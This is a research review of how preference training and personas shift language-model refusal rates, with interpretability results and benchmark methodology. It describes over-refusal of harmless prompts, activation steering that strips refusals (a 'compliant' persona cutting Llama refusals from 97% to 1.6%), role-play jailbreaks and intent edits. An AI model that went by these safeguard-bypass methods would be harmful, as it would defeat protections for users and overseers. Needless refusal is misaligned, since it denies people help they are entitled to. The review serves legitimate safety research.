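Refusals of harmless twins fell in all four models, but refusals on OR-Bench rose in two and fell in two. Most of the preference pairs for Apertus 8B favoured answering, and only about 9% were designed to teach refusal. But its OR-Bench refusals rose, so the balance of the pairs alone doesn't predict how refusals will change on a different test.

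Some of the refusals in these tables may have been appropriate. Safety experts who reviewed a sample of the template prompts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, and a judge model classified about 20% of OR-Bench prompts as harmful.

### Why DPO can appear to have opposite effects

After DPO, Olmo 3 7B was more willing to help with harmful requests, while Olmo 3 32B was less willing to answer sensitive survey questions. Both findings can be correct because the studies differed in several ways.

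One difference between the studies is what they count as declining. Latif and colleagues counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, while Zahraei and colleagues counted missing answers to survey questions about the model's views. A model can learn to help more with borderline requests while also learning to say that an AI has no personal opinions, and each measure would miss the change that the other detects.

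The survey prompts also assigned the model a nationality as a persona. A rise in refusals could come from a lower threshold t or a larger persona shift b in the equation from the first section. The results for each stage cannot separate the two because they use only prompts with a persona.

Model size is a less likely explanation, because Zahraei and colleagues report that excess refusal also increased from stage to stage across the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 families, which include 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Size may still affect how large the increase is, given the difference between the two finished Olmo models.

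Preference data could move the two kinds of refusal in opposite directions. In many of Olmo 3's pairs, the preferred answer comes from the larger of two Qwen models. If the larger model helps more with borderline requests but also disclaims opinions more often, DPO would teach both habits. This is speculative, because none of these studies checked the pairs for this pattern. Lu and colleagues' experiments show only that DPO on general preference data can weaken refusals without any data that targets safety.

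The strongest evidence that the choice of prompts matters comes from Neuwinger and colleagues, who tested two checkpoints of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B, one from before its preference and reinforcement learning stages and one from after.

| Test | After SFT | Finished Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful template prompts answered (not English) | 5.6% | 15.1% |
| Harmless twins refused (English) | 45.5% | 12.9% |
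| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | 19.2% | 9.0% |
| OR-Bench prompts refused | 10.1% | 52.5% |

The template prompts come from WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful prompts. JailbreakBench is another public test set. The model became more permissive on the first four tests and much more restrictive on OR-Bench. Differences in size, pretraining or preference data cannot explain this, because every row compares the same two checkpoints. The harmful prompts in OR-Bench cannot fully explain the rise in refusals there either. If they make up 20% of the set, they could account for at most 20 of the 42 percentage points.

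Olmo 3 is better described as having several refusal thresholds than one, because a single threshold on one scale of risk cannot rise and fall at the same time. The thresholds vary with the subject and form of the request, and later training can move them independently. A statement such as "DPO raises the refusal threshold" is therefore incomplete without the requests and preference data it applies to.

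### What released checkpoints cannot separate

Even a consistent change after DPO would not show that the DPO algorithm caused it. Labunets makes this point about Olmo 2, whose released checkpoints differ in training objectives, data and number of updates. Olmo 3's DPO stage likewise introduced new prompts and answers along with a new loss function. SFT on the same preferred answers might have had much the same effect.

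Researchers could test this by training two copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, one with DPO and the other by imitating only the preferred answers. They could measure the effect of the data by keeping the algorithm fixed and changing the preference pairs. Neuwinger and colleagues came closer to this second test by applying one recipe to several models, but each model generated its own pairs, so both the starting model and the data varied.

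Released checkpoints are a weaker test of the pretraining view. All the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 versions share one base model, so comparing them cannot show how different pretraining would have changed the effect of SFT. The first row of the Olmo 3 table also does not measure a model trained only on ordinary text, because the midtraining text included instruction data.

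## How a persona acts on refusal inside the model

Even when a study compares the same requests with and without a persona, refusal rates can hide how the persona has its effect. Suppose that a persona makes every request look less risky to the model by an amount δ. In the equation from the first section, r becomes r − δ, so

**logit P(refuse) = a(r − δ − t) = a(r − t) − aδ**

This is the ordinary refusal curve with a persona shift of b = −aδ. A persona that made the model less likely to refuse at a given level of apparent risk, without changing the apparent risk itself, could produce exactly the same refusal rates. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to tell whether a persona changed the apparent risk or the model's response to it.

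If personas change how the model assesses requests, or move activations along the refusal direction, then persona sensitivity is part of the refusal mechanism. If they act elsewhere in the model, a developer could train two models to refuse equally often, yet a persona could still sway one much more easily than the other.

### User personas and the refusal direction

In *Who's asking?*, an early study of this question, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) worked mostly with Llama 2 13B chat. They found a direction in the activations for each of several user personas, such as selfish, altruistic and law-abiding, then added or subtracted these directions while the model responded to 100 thinly disguised harmful requests. The unaltered model answered 39% of the requests, and subtracting the "selfish" direction raised this to 52%.

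The personas that raised the answer rate most when subtracted also had the directions most similar to the refusal direction. Their cosine similarities were 0.88 for selfish, 0.76 for power-seeking and 0.74 for unlawful, compared with an average of 0.59. On this evidence alone, a user persona might do little more than shift the model's activations along the refusal direction.

These similarities are probably inflated, though. The researchers built the directions from yes-or-no questions, and directions that shared a "yes" answer tended to look alike whatever they were about. Even the opposite directions for refusing and complying were similar in the late layers. The link between geometry and effect also comes from a small set of personas, and the researchers didn't test whether it predicts the effects of new ones.

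Subtracting the refusal direction raised the answer rate only to about 42%, less than subtracting selfishness did. Personas therefore seemed to do more than move activations along that direction. But this refusal direction was weak compared with the one Du and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, whose removal almost eliminated refusals.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also had the model describe its own altered activations. When they subtracted selfishness, the model interpreted requests more charitably. For example, it described a user who wanted misinformation about a current event as someone presenting a "fictional study" to make readers think critically. It was also more likely to call the user's motives "good" than when they added selfishness.

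### Assessing harm and declining

A more charitable reading changes the model's assessment of a request, which is distinct from its decision to decline. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in three open-weight models. Activations at the end of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply, grouped by whether the model would refuse. A harmless request that the model wrongly refused therefore resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second.

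The researchers then altered each signal separately. They gave the models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Moving activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while moving them along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no.

Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. This fits the earlier evidence that much of a model's ability to recognise harm comes from pretraining, while fine-tuning has more influence on how the model responds to it. It also means a persona could act on either signal.

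### The user's inferred intent

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what models infer about users from ordinary conversations. They trained a small component to compress a conversation into a short list of numbers. A second copy of the model, which never saw the conversation, had to use those numbers to match the first copy's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial.

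This method gave almost the same direction for four user attributes in all three models tested, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B. The attributes were benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational rather than hostile manner. The average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.91, so the models seem to place users on a single scale from harmless to suspect.

In Llama, the only model in the refusal experiments, a user's position on this scale predicted refusals well. Across 390 prompts, the predictions were right 88% of the time and had an AUC of 0.94. AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a score ranks cases:

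**AUC = P(a refused prompt scores higher than an answered one)**

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, where a higher score means that the user looks more adversarial. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every refused prompt scores higher than every answered one. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on which score a researcher picks as the cut-off between predicting a refusal and predicting an answer.

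A high AUC does not show that the inferred intent causes refusals. The model had to infer the user's intent from the prompt, so a dangerous request could make the user look adversarial and also trigger a refusal through a separate mechanism. The inferred intent would then predict refusals even if changing it did not affect them.

Holmov and colleagues tested for causation by editing the model's inference about the user's intent without changing the request. Moving the inferred intent from adversarial towards benign cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, a shift of about −3.4 in log-odds. Random edits of the same size had a much weaker effect, and editing the user's inferred gender had no more effect than a random edit. The model still refused most of the requests, so their content continued to matter.

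Gender is only one unrelated attribute, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of income or politics. The edits also affected attributes they weren't meant to change. In separate tests on Llama, editing an attribute changed the model's answer about that attribute 78% of the time and its answers about the other attributes 37% of the time. Because intent shares its direction with trust and friendliness, the experiment can't show which of them affects refusal. It also can't show whether the edit made the request itself look less harmful or acted at a later point.

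### Stated and inferred personas

A persona that a user states may not have the same effect as one the model infers. Holmov and colleagues trained classifiers to detect attributes users stated outright. For Llama, these classifiers scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on attributes the model inferred from natural conversations.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that editing Llama 2's activations towards well-meaning traits made it answer more harmful requests, but of the well-meaning personas they described in words, only "curious" significantly raised the answer rate. Written descriptions also made the model refuse more harmless requests, whether the persona was well-meaning or not. The researchers speculate that the model gives less weight to virtues that users claim than to vices they admit. Experiments that state a user's biography may therefore poorly predict how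 a model treats users whose character it has to infer.

Even when a prompt has no persona, the model has default assumptions about the user. In all three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the default user was male, European, middle-income and benign, although their confidence was high only for the benign intent. This default depends partly on the conversations the researchers used. But if a model already treats the user as benign, adding a persona with good intentions may do little to reduce refusals.

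### An assigned persona in the late layers

An assigned persona changes the character the model plays, not how it represents the user. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) gave two models a "compliant" persona by adding it directly to their activations, then tested them on 313 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5 7B.

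The simplest explanation would be that the compliant persona is refusal with its sign reversed, so that adding one cancels the other. The angle between the two directions shows otherwise. A push of length L along the persona direction changes the refusal signal by

**change along the refusal direction = L cos θ**

where θ is the angle between the directions. If they were exact opposites, cos θ would be −1 and the whole push would work against refusal. The measured cosines were −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, or angles of about 100° and 106°. The part of the push that opposed refusal was therefore only 18% or 28% of its length, and most of it pointed elsewhere. This rules out the simple version of cancellation, in which persona and refusal are two ends of one direction. A long enough push could still cancel the refusal signal through its small opposing part, so Zhong and Li also tested what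 happened when they removed the persona again.

| Change to the model | Llama: requests refused | Qwen: requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, then a random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

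Removing the persona at the layer where it was added restored refusals almost completely, but this partly just undoes the addition. Removing it two layers later is a more informative test, because the model had processed the persona further by then. This still restored most of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's, while removing a random direction did almost nothing. Removal four layers later was much less effective, probably because the layers in between had already acted on the persona.

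Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal but the persona stops it from being expressed in the reply. When they strengthened the refusal direction in the late layers with the persona present, refusals rose to between 43% and 66% in Llama and to about 70% in Qwen. Strengthening it in an early layer did not help, but that result is hard to interpret because the change seems to have disrupted the replies in another way. A safety classifier flagged 98.1% of Llama's replies as unsafe, while a second judge found almost no harmful information in them.

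### Fewer refusals without more help

Only some of Llama's lost refusals became harmful answers. With the persona added, automated judges flagged 42.2% of its replies as harmful. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor flagged as harmful. Zhong and Li call these "degenerate" and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic. The persona may have blocked the refusal without leading the model to a usable answer. All 50 of the model's replies to harmless questions were coherent, so the persona had not damaged its replies in general.

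The 56.2% may still overstate the incoherence, because the group contains every reply that fit neither of the other two labels. Even without the persona, 25.9% of Qwen's replies fell into this group. Some of those were probably harmless partial answers, or refusals worded in ways that the keyword search missed.

The choice of persona also limits the result. Zhong and Li defined "compliant" by contrasting characters who answer fully with characters who withhold information, which is close to contrasting compliance with refusal. A pirate or schoolteacher persona might have much less effect in the same layers. Zhong and Li also added the persona to the activations instead of describing it in a prompt.

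Personas assigned in words seem to act at a similar stage. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found that role-play in four open-weight models left the harm signal largely intact at the request but weakened it where the answer begins. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a persona component distinct from refusal, although whether it opposed refusal depended on the model's architecture.

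### Distance from the Assistant character

Personas can also change what a model puts in its answer without affecting whether it refuses. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared 275 roles in three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the Assistant, the helpful AI character the models play by default. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were close to it, while ghost and bard were far from it.

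The further a role took a model from the Assistant persona, the more often the model gave harmful answers later in the conversation. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Moving the models back towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned a harmful persona, but added few refusals. The models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, so a study that counted only refusals would miss most of this change. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B played an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

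Zhong and Li's measurements in two models are consistent with this. Both the refusal direction and the compliant persona were nearly perpendicular to the Assistant axis, with cosines between −0.12 and 0.13. The activations therefore represent resemblance to the Assistant, compliance and refusal as largely separate properties.

The Assistant axis also seems to exist before post-training. In Gemma 2 27B, roles differed along nearly the same main dimensions in the base and chat models. When the researchers steered base models along the chat models' axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Some of a model's response to personas may therefore come from pretraining, even if most of its refusals come from fine-tuning.

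### Equal refusal rates, different persona sensitivity

Persona sensitivity seems to be part of the refusal mechanism for some personas but not others. The user's inferred intent appears to be one of the inputs to refusal, whereas the compliant persona acts late, on whether a refusal signal affects the reply. Both experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and requests from the same benchmark, but the edits differed in kind and strength, so the gap between the resulting refusal rates, 62% and 1.6%, does not show that assigned personas matter more than user personas.

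With a late influence of this kind, two models can get the same score on a safety test without personas and still differ greatly in persona sensitivity. Suppose both refuse 90% of a set of requests without a persona. If a persona shifts b by −1 in one model and −4 in the other, their refusal rates fall to 77% and 14%.

Real models seem to differ in this way. Zhong and Li's compliant persona shifted the log-odds of refusal by about −7.7 in Llama and −1.6 in Qwen, though this comparison is rough because they scaled the push separately for each model. In *The Assistant Axis*, researchers moved models away from their default Assistant identity. Llama 3.3 70B was the most likely to take on another identity, Qwen 3 32B was the most likely to claim to be human, and Gemma 2 27B usually took on nonhuman characters.

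### What is known about closed models

These experiments require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat them on closed models. No comparable results are public for most closed models, although some developers have published narrower studies.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. In pretraining text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on offensive passages and on attempts to bypass the model's safety training, including one that assigned the model the role of a career counsellor with no ethics. The feature shows that a closed model can represent a persona internally, but its activity does not measure refusal.

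Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a collection of research on model internals, describes a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 multiple-choice questions, each paired with a statement of harmful intent. Kauvar's *Circuit Vignette* examines how playing a preschool student changed the same model's answer to one prompt, but that example did not involve refusal.

Other researchers have only behavioural evidence. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, told Claude Sonnet 5 that the user was a well-known figure in AI. On average, this did not change how often the model refused borderline requests outright, but some names changed how suspicious it was and how much help it gave. Without access to the model's activations, they could not tell whether a name changed its assessment of the request or acted at a later stage.

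## How open-weight and API-served models are compared

Outside researchers usually compare closed models with open-weight ones by sending both the same requests and counting refusals. The counts depend on how the researchers access each model, what they treat as a refusal and which models they choose. Any of these choices can create or hide a difference between open-weight and closed models.

### Which endpoint a study tests

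Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the testing company's Safety Index, which covers 56 models. The company's stated rule is to test proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) and to run open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This is meant to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model.

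The rule suits that aim because an attacker can download open weights and run them without filters, but cannot turn off a closed model's filters. It also means that the index compares open-weight models without filters to closed models with them. In the equation from the section on serving stacks, an open-weight model's result reflects only m, the model's own refusal rate, while a closed model's reflects qf + (1 − q)m.

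Suppose an open-weight model and a closed model would each refuse 70% of harmful requests on their own. If the closed model's service also blocks half of all requests at random, and each block counts as a refusal, the closed model appears to refuse 85%. If the closed model alone refused only 60%, it would appear to refuse 80%, which is still more than the open-weight model.

The index can therefore help a reader judge which model is harder to misuse, but not whether the closed model's weights have a lower refusal threshold. The same caution applies to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), which reports that open-weight models fared worst in a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. A reader would need to know which endpoints the tracker tested before attributing that result to the weights.

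A local test also doesn't show how an open-weight model behaves in a product that has filters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades two Mistral models, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, as "Fair" through the API and "Good" with a filter on their output. A comparison that included only one version of each would make Mistral's models look better or worse depending on the version.

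The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects on which the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and ideology. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to refusals of questions like the sensitive survey items that Zahraei and colleagues used. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both release open-weight models, developed the risk categories behind the index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

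The overall score also combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusing. If refusals made up 60% of the score, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 82. A model that refuses 70% and answers 100% would get the same score, although the second model's refusal threshold is much higher.

### Requests that the service blocks

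Some studies count the service's refusals separately from the model's. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models through the marketplace OpenRouter. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned an error. The rate was 9.5% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, 3.0% for the versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and zero for the open-weight models. These figures are minimums, because a filter that returns an ordinary-looking refusal or passes the request to another model produces no error.

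Researchers also differ in how they count blocked requests. Weidener and colleagues recorded them as refusals. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, removes them from the total and reports them separately. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise harmful humour, counts a blocked reply as a judgement that the item is harmful. Blocks affected well under 1% of items in that test, so the choice made little difference.

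It can make a large difference when blocks are common. Suppose a service blocks 20 of 100 requests and the model refuses 24 of the other 80.

| Treatment of blocked requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as refusals | 44% |
| Leave them out | 30% |
| Count them as something other than a refusal | 24% |

Leaving out the requests the filter blocked gives the model's refusal rate only on those that passed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. If the filter blocked the 20 most dangerous requests, and the model would have refused them all too, its own refusal rate on the full set would be 44%.

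### How researchers recognise a refusal

The method of detecting refusals that takes the least computation is string matching, which searches replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It can group together refusals made for different reasons. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in the first round of data collection cited the length of the text, not its subject. String matching can also miss refusals. When the researchers prompted DeepSeek in Chinese, it flagged content with an error code instead of a sentence.

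Many recent studies use another language model as a judge. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and checked it against human labels for 100 replies. It agreed on 95 when deciding whether a reply complied fully, partly or not at all. Because 77 of the replies were refusals or other non-compliance, a judge could agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

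The judge made five errors in 100 and had a kappa of 0.857, which implies a chance agreement of about 65%. That reliability is high for an average over many models, but the errors could still matter when two models differ by only a few percentage points.

One safeguard is to score results in more than one way. According to its *Research Disclaimer*, the security firm CLS Labs uses three kinds of scoring, including keyword matching and Google's Gemini as a judge, and different criteria may give different results. A panel reduces the influence of any one judge, but it cannot correct an error that all its members share. Scale AI's *Fortress*, one of the tests the Safety Index draws on, uses a panel of language models and a separate scoring guide for each request.

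Detection errors distort a comparison most when they are more common for one model than another. Suppose two models each refuse 80% of requests, but the detection method misses 2% of one model's refusals and 10% of the other's because the second model words them unusually. The measured refusal rates would be 78.4% and 72%, a 6.4-point gap caused entirely by detection errors.

### Partial answers and different versions of a test

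A yes-or-no score also hides partial answers. In Li and colleagues' study, models complied fully with 17% of the harmful requests and partly with another 4%. The researchers judged replies by what the model did, so if a model said it could not help but then completed the task, they counted the reply as compliance. String matching would probably count the same reply as a refusal.

For reasoning models, researchers must also decide whether to grade the reasoning. Ubicloud found that open-weight models sometimes refused in the visible answer but included the prohibited content in their reasoning. These replies passed tests that grade only the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so a test of what an attacker could obtain should probably grade the reasoning too.

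Even studies that use the same benchmark may not have used the same test. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and notes how the procedure differs from that of each original benchmark:

- The original XSTest evaluation used a four-level scale, with two human annotators and GPT-4 as judges. The results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* come from runs without a system prompt and appear as correct or incorrect.
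- The original SimpleSafetyTests study used two system prompts, while the results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* come from runs with none.
- The original HarmBench wrapped its requests in 16 attack methods. For Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the leaderboard sent the requests directly and used a different classifier to grade the replies.

Researchers could mistake a change in procedure for a difference between models if they take a closed model's score from one version of a benchmark and an open-weight model's score from another. Saving the models' replies helps avoid this mistake. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* contains phrase-matching scores but also the full replies, which other researchers can regrade with a judge model.

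### Prompts, settings and sessions

The measured gap between models can depend heavily on their reasoning settings. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) told models to persuade a user of a harmful view and measured how often the models tried. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time with its reasoning setting on low and about 25% with it on high. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried at either setting.

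The system prompt had a smaller effect. Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time after the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one calling the task a research study and the other urging the model to try its hardest.

Results can also be harder to repeat for closed models than for open-weight models, whose downloaded copies stay the same. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate of harmful attempts fluctuated widely from one Gemini Pro release to the next, and some of the endpoints no longer exist.

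Repeated sampling shows how consistently a model treats each request, but it is a poor substitute for more requests. If researchers send each request k times, the n replies contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

**effective number = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]**

Here ρ is the correlation between replies to the same request. With 10 requests, 10 repeats each and a ρ of 0.9, the 100 replies give about as much information as 11 independent ones. Values this high are plausible, since Gondil found that few requests had refusal rates near 50%.

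The repeats also need to be independent. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta tested four models on 400 flawed prompts, such as ambiguous or contradictory ones, to see whether the models would answer when they should have asked for clarification or declined. At first, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a cascade of refusals on the ambiguous prompts, which none of the other models did. The prompts had run in sequence in a shared thread. The cascade, which had looked like a property of Claude, vanished when Gupta repeated the test with a separate session for each prompt.

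This probably happened because one refusal in the conversation made the next more likely, much as Anthropic's early assistant could stay evasive after a single objectionable request. Gupta's result also shows that a comparison can be unfair even when all models are tested the same way, because the flaw in the procedure affected only one of them.

### A typical comparison and its problems

Researchers often compare a varied group of open-weight models with one or two well-known closed ones. For *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that fights antisemitism, gave 17 open models 10 prompts about antisemitic or dangerous subjects, 10 times each. It also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 for comparison.

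String matching produced three rates for each model: refusals (R), evasions (E) and harmful content (H). Phrases such as "for educational purposes only" counted as evasion, and words such as "weapon" and "racist" counted as signs of harmful content. The researchers combined the rates into a "guardrail score":

**score = w₁R + w₂(1 − E) + (1 − w₁ − w₂)(1 − H)**

The weights w₁ and w₂ varied by prompt. A model that refuses everything scores 1, while one that answers every prompt harmlessly, for example by explaining why a stereotype is false, scores 1 − w₁. It could lose more points if its explanation contained the word "racist", although ADL also used human review to limit such mistakes.

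GPT-4o scored 0.94, ahead of almost every open model. But GPT-5 scored only 0.75, below the 0.84 of Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4. GPT-5 also refused 69% of the time, closer to Phi-4's 63% than to GPT-4o's 82%. ADL suggests that GPT-5's training on safe completions partly explains its lower score. If so, the score is lower partly because of the scoring method.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b had the highest score in the study, 0.99. It refused nearly every prompt, so ADL treated it as an outlier and left it out of most results. ADL had good reasons not to call it the safest model, but leaving it out also removed the clearest evidence that an open-weight model can have a very low refusal threshold.

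The models also differed in size and release date. The open group included a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Phi-3 model with 3.8 billion. ADL found that replies improved from the smallest Phi-3 model to a larger one and then to Phi-4. Size or release date may therefore explain some of the gap between the open group and GPT-4o. ADL describes the study as exploratory and does not report system prompts, sampling settings or safety settings.

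Li and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing models within families. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with 70B and Qwen3 8B with 32B to study size, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 to study release date. However, the four models they compared across developers were all closed, so the design does not match an open-weight model with a closed one of similar size and age.

The same limitation makes correlations hard to interpret. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), a study of when AI agents intervene in public forums, found that the remaining differences between models correlated with whether their weights were open or closed, not with how the researchers had wrapped the prompt. Openness could be a proxy for size, tuning or the provider's service.

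### Percentage points and log-odds

Persona sensitivity is also hard to compare because models start from different refusal rates. The first section showed that the same persona shift, b, changes refusal rates by different amounts at different levels of risk, and this also happens across models. The table shows three invented models that each receive 1,000 requests with a persona and 1,000 without. The persona adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal in every model.

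| Model | No persona | With persona | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds | Standard error of the log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 97% | 98.9% | 1.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 | 1 | 1.17 |

In percentage points, model A looks about 12 times as sensitive as B and more than 130 times as sensitive as C. For a small shift, the change in the refusal rate p is roughly

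**Δp ≈ b × p(1 − p)**

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%. Ranking models by percentage-point change therefore partly ranks them by how close their starting rates are to 50%.

Percentage points still matter to users because they show how many more requests a model refuses. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly the persona affects refusals, but they are imprecise when refusal rates are near 0% or 100%, as the last column shows. Model C refuses about one request without the persona and three with it, too few to distinguish a log-odds shift of 1 from no shift. If a model refuses nothing, its log-odds are not finite.

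Log-odds calculated from an average can also mislead. A model might refuse half its requests almost every time, with log-odds of 5, and answer the other half almost every time, with log-odds of −5. Its average refusal rate would be 50%, like model A's. A persona that added 1 to the log-odds of every request would raise that average only to 50.8%, because hardly any requests were close enough to the threshold for the persona to change the outcome. Log-odds calculated from the average would therefore show a shift of only 0.03.

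The solution is to estimate a separate baseline for each request. The Stanford AIMS Lab does this for HarmBench with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing:

**p = σ(θ − z)**

Here p is the probability of a safe reply, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Each model has its own θ and each request its own z. One of the 81 models gave the same kind of reply to all 400 requests, so its θ has no finite value. A persona study could add a term for each persona and compare that term across models. The study would need requests near every model's threshold, or the estimates for some models would be as imprecise as model C's.

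### Separating the weights from the service

A better experiment would run one open-weight model locally and through a host's API, each with and without the same filter. In each of these four set-ups, the researchers would test every request with every persona and with no persona. The invented results below show what they could learn. In this example, the filter blocks 40% of requests at random, regardless of the persona.

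| Set-up | No persona | With persona | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no filter | 20% | 40% | +0.98 |
| Local, with filter | 52% | 64% | +0.50 |
| API, no filter | 30% | 53% | +0.97 |
| API, with filter | 58% | 71.8% | +0.61 |

Comparing the two set-ups without a filter shows that something about the host raises the refusal rate but barely affects persona sensitivity. A hidden system prompt could be the cause. As in the earlier example, the filter makes the model look less sensitive to the persona than it is, here even when sensitivity is measured in log-odds.

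Researchers should therefore record the filter's decision and the model's reply separately for every request, including those the filter would block. They could then measure q and m on the same requests and avoid the selection problem that comes from leaving out blocked ones. They could also see whether the persona changes the filter's decisions, which they can't determine from the total refusal rate.

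The local and hosted copies must also be the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists several ways hosts of one open-weight model can differ, including safety wrappers, context windows and quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory. It distinguishes claims about the exact released weights from claims about a named variant or a whole family. To make a claim about the exact weights, researchers would need to confirm which weights the host uses and run the local copy at the same precision. They would also need to use the same system prompt and sampling settings, and start a new session for each request.

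For a closed model, only the developer can run all four set-ups. Outsiders can come closest by comparing two products that share a model but have different filters, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Researchers with access to both could test whether the stricter filters change the effect of a persona, but they could not test the model without the rest of Anthropic's service.

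## How much personas change refusal rates

On harmless tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate rose by 18 percentage points when the prompt described the user, while the rate for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B fell by 22 points when the prompt gave the model a personality. Averaging such experiments would hide both effects, so personas that describe the user should be analyzed separately from those assigned to the model.

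### User personas in earlier chat models

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests from simulated users, with five biographies for each identity. They used only requests that the model had refused for some but not all of 22 trial personas. These requests were therefore close to the model's refusal threshold, and personas would probably have mattered less on a random sample of requests.

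The user's politics strongly affected requests for political content, such as a case for nationalising major industries.

| Type of request | Refused for conservative users | Refused for liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal-leaning | 68% | 40% |

The gaps are about 1.4 and 1.2 in log-odds, in opposite directions. Neither persona made GPT-3.5 more cautious in general, because the effect depended on whether the request fitted the user's views. The user's politics had no significant effect on how often it refused requests for censored information, such as how to do something illegal.

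GPT-3.5 also seemed to infer users' politics from irrelevant details, such as which American football team they supported. The more Republican a team's fans were, the more the model's refusals to a supporter of that team resembled its refusals to conservatives (correlation 0.42, p = 0.02).

The evidence on age, gender and ethnicity is weaker. GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored information more often from women than from men, and more often from Asian-Americans than from other ethnic groups. But Li and colleagues also found significantly different refusal rates for these requests between two sets of biographies for the same ethnicity. Some of the gap between men and women could therefore come from the particular biographies used rather than from gender.

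Whether GPT-3.5 had a persona did not change the total number of refusals, but it did change their style. With a persona, the model used fewer stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and more often steered the conversation elsewhere. A keyword search alone would therefore have made it look as if personas reduce refusals.

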